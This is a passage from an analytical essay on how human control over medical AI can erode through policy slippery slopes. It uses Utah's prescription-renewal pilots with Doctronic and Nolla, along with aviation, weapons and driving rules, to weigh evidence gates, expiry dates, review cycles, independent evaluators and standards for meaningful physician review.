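Neither 91% nor 97% would meet Legion's standard, but software that disagrees with a physician isn't necessarily wrong. According to slides in State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, reviewers agree with Doctronic's AI as often as they agree with each other. If two careful physicians agree on 95% of cases, software that perfectly imitates one of them will agree with the other only 95% of the time. A 98% pass mark would then exclude good software, unless the reviewers became more willing to defer to it.

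A gate can also let weak software through by luck. To pass the first gate, Legion can have at most four disagreements in its first 250 requests. If physicians would disagree with its AI 3% of the time in the long run, Legion would still have about a 13% chance of passing. It would almost certainly fail the second gate, which allows only nine disagreements in 1,000 requests, but by then the pharmacies would already have received the prescriptions.

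Hollowing is a more serious problem because it makes the evidence look better. If physicians stop reading the cases, they agree with the AI more often, which allows it to advance. Doctronic's own physicians did the early reviews, and the company benefits when the AI advances. The office could ask physicians to decide before they see the AI's decision, or plant unsafe renewals and count how many the physicians reject. Nolla's first stage requires two independent physicians to approve each prescription, which helps if neither knows what the other decided.

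A gate also restricts only the system it applies to. In January 2026, Doctronic's founders told Fortune (2026) that they hoped to move from renewing prescriptions to writing new ones in low-risk cases. In April, Utah reassured its medical licensing board that Doctronic's AI could not start new prescriptions. In October, the state let another company, Nolla, use AI to write new prescriptions for acne, the first such pilot in Utah (Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*).

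The state didn't break its word, because Nolla is a different company and can prescribe only mild skin treatments. But physicians had checked every Doctronic renewal in advance for at least seven months, so Utah had little or no evidence about prescriptions issued without that check. All three pilots it approved in October could eventually provide care plans or medication without human review, according to *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (Vaidya, 2026). The state mentions about 40 more proposals in its slides. Utah could therefore enforce every gate strictly and still steadily reduce human control by approving wider pilots.

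### Baselines and expiry dates

Comparing each revision with the original rule counters small-change tolerance, as it did for the bank committee that refused to go beyond level 6. Under this approach, delegates working on UN Regulation 171, on driver assistance, would have had to compare the June 2026 amendments with the 2024 version and find evidence about the whole change. China's delegate asked for something close to this.

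Such a comparison takes little work. A drafter can attach a table listing every requirement in the first version and what has happened to it since. Rule-makers should be able to replace a mistaken baseline, but in a separate decision, so that nobody resets it while updating something else.

With an expiry date, a looser rule ends unless someone acts to keep it. Expiry dates fail if extensions become routine. Some operators needed extensions to keep flying Cessna Citation jets with one pilot, yet the FAA began a thorough review of compliance only in 2024, forty years after the first exemptions.

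An expiry date on an AI pilot is credible only if someone can do the AI's work the next day. Utah's pilots expire after 12 months. Doctronic's agreement allows one extension of up to a year, but according to its more recent FAQ, the office may grant two, so a trial can now last three years. As a trial goes on, more patients depend on it, and fewer ordinary clinics may be prepared to take the work back.

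Nolla's pilot can restore tighter control faster. A severe adverse event pauses its autonomous prescribing and returns every case to physicians, so nobody first has to persuade others that the looser tier was a mistake. However, the company needs enough physicians available to take those cases.

### Should reviews happen every year?

A fixed yearly review makes officials look at a rule they might otherwise ignore, but it also gives them an opportunity each year to loosen it. Suppose each review has a 10% chance of removing a safeguard, and nobody ever restores one. After ten years, the chance that the safeguard is gone is 10% with a single review and 65% with yearly reviews. If each yearly review also has a 10% chance of restoring a missing safeguard, the 65% falls to 45%.

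These figures exaggerate the danger of yearly reviews, because less changes in one year than in ten. But they show that the danger depends heavily on whether reviewers tighten rules as well as loosen them. Frequent reviews don't have to weaken a tier. By its fourth review in 2024, Canada's directive on automated decisions had kept its main limit and widened its scope.

Reviewers' instructions probably matter more than how often they meet. The US memorandum that requires yearly reviews of the weapons directive also requires agencies to remove barriers to rapid deployment, so the reviews are more likely to loosen the directive than tighten it. More balanced instructions would have reviewers consider which rules to tighten as well as which to remove, and would require new evidence before they drop any human check.

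### Who judges the evidence, and who sees the reasons?

Independent evaluation guards against Volokh's erroneous evaluation slope, in which people credit the first step with benefits it didn't produce. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (JAMA Health Forum, 2026) calls the Doctronic pilot's safeguards meaningful. According to TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot*, the same analysis noted that evidence before launch was limited and called for independent evaluation and public reporting.

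Utah has since arranged for a third party to check Doctronic's data and announced outside evaluators along with the October pilots (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*). But the AI office approves the evaluators of new proposals, and its aims include fostering innovation as well as protecting the public. Evaluators chosen by the medical board would have less reason to please the office that runs the trials.

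Tiers of human control also need money. The Senate draft on autonomous weapons would have a Pentagon test office check that the weapons work in realistic conditions, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

Publishing the reasons for an exception helps against slopes of arguments, because outsiders can check whether those reasons also cover the next exception. Doctronic's proposal gave at least two reasons for its pilot. One was that routine renewals are low-risk, which doesn't support automating riskier care. Another was that most Utah counties are short of primary care physicians, which could justify automating almost any kind of care. Utah publishes its agreements, but it would also help to know which of these reasons persuaded the state. The Pentagon must now record why a weapon is exempt from senior review, but outsiders can't see those records.

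### What the reviewer needs

The most direct protection against hollowing is to set minimum standards for a reviewer's time, information and power to refuse. Utah's AI office posted a draft law on 24 November 2026 that moves toward such standards, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026). The draft sorts medical AI into three classes. An assistive system takes no clinical action until a clinician decides, a directive system acts under an approved protocol before the clinician's review, and an autonomous system works without "meaningful review".

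Under the draft, a review is meaningful only if it covers "the specific output for the specific individual" before that output reaches the patient. A physician who approved 200 renewals with one click would presumably not meet this standard. The draft also lists five things that don't count as meaningful review.

Doctronic's agreement shows why a definition is useful. The state promises not to discipline a provider whose only part in a renewal is "being the named prescriber". After the first phase, a prescription can therefore carry the name of a physician who hasn't looked at it. The patient can still sue if something goes wrong, so someone remains responsible even if no one exercised judgment.

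A time standard would also show when human review is practical. Doctronic's founders expected tens of thousands of patients in the first year. If a physician needs five minutes for each renewal, 30,000 renewals take 2,500 hours, or the work of fewer than two full-time physicians. At that scale, it would be hard to argue that reviewing every renewal is impractical. The argument would be much stronger for three million renewals, which would need about 125 physicians.

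Better information may matter as much as more time. Doctronic's physicians judged renewals from what the AI had gathered, so they might miss a symptom it hadn't asked about. Seeing the patient's medical record or calling a sample of patients would give them a source of information other than the AI, like the original reports about families that staff in Allegheny County could read.

Finally, refusing must be as easy as approving. It is harder for a bank analyst who has to explain only her rejections. Utah says it writes its agreements so that a company gains nothing by referring fewer cases to humans. That is the right aim, but a company that sells quick renewals may still prefer fewer interruptions.

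### What these safeguards cost

All these safeguards protect bad rules as well as good ones. If a constitution had required a human driver in every car, Waymo could not have run its driverless service, which has had far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. A law requiring human approval of every command from a coding agent would keep people reviewing commands even though software does it much better than typical reviewers.

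An evidence gate can also block a change permanently if the required evidence could only come from the looser tier. Europe's aviation regulator has partly avoided this by planning to test new cockpit systems while both pilots are still at the controls. Similarly, in Utah's first phase, a physician checks the AI's recommendation before the patient gets the drug.

Fear of later steps can stop useful first ones, a loss Volokh calls the slippery slope inefficiency. He suggests that people who worry about slippery slopes might oppose even small changes unless the benefits are large. Someone who followed that rule might have stopped the Utah trial. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board called for the trial to be suspended immediately, partly because they feared the AI would authorise renewals without enough clinical oversight. The state refused because a physician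 was still reviewing every renewal, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026).

Suspending the trial at that point would have removed little risk and stopped the collection of data. Patients might also have lost little, since the state had no robust evidence of benefits yet. The board's fear made more sense for the later phases, which the AI office could allow without a vote in the legislature.

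A precommitment might have suited both sides better. If ending physician review of every renewal had required an act of the legislature, board members who accepted supervised renewals would have had less reason to oppose the first phase. Volokh also suggests compromises in which each side gains something, so that neither gains momentum for its next demand by appearing to have won. Utah's draft law could be such a compromise if it gave companies a permanent route to approval and physicians a definition of review that a later agreement couldn't waive.
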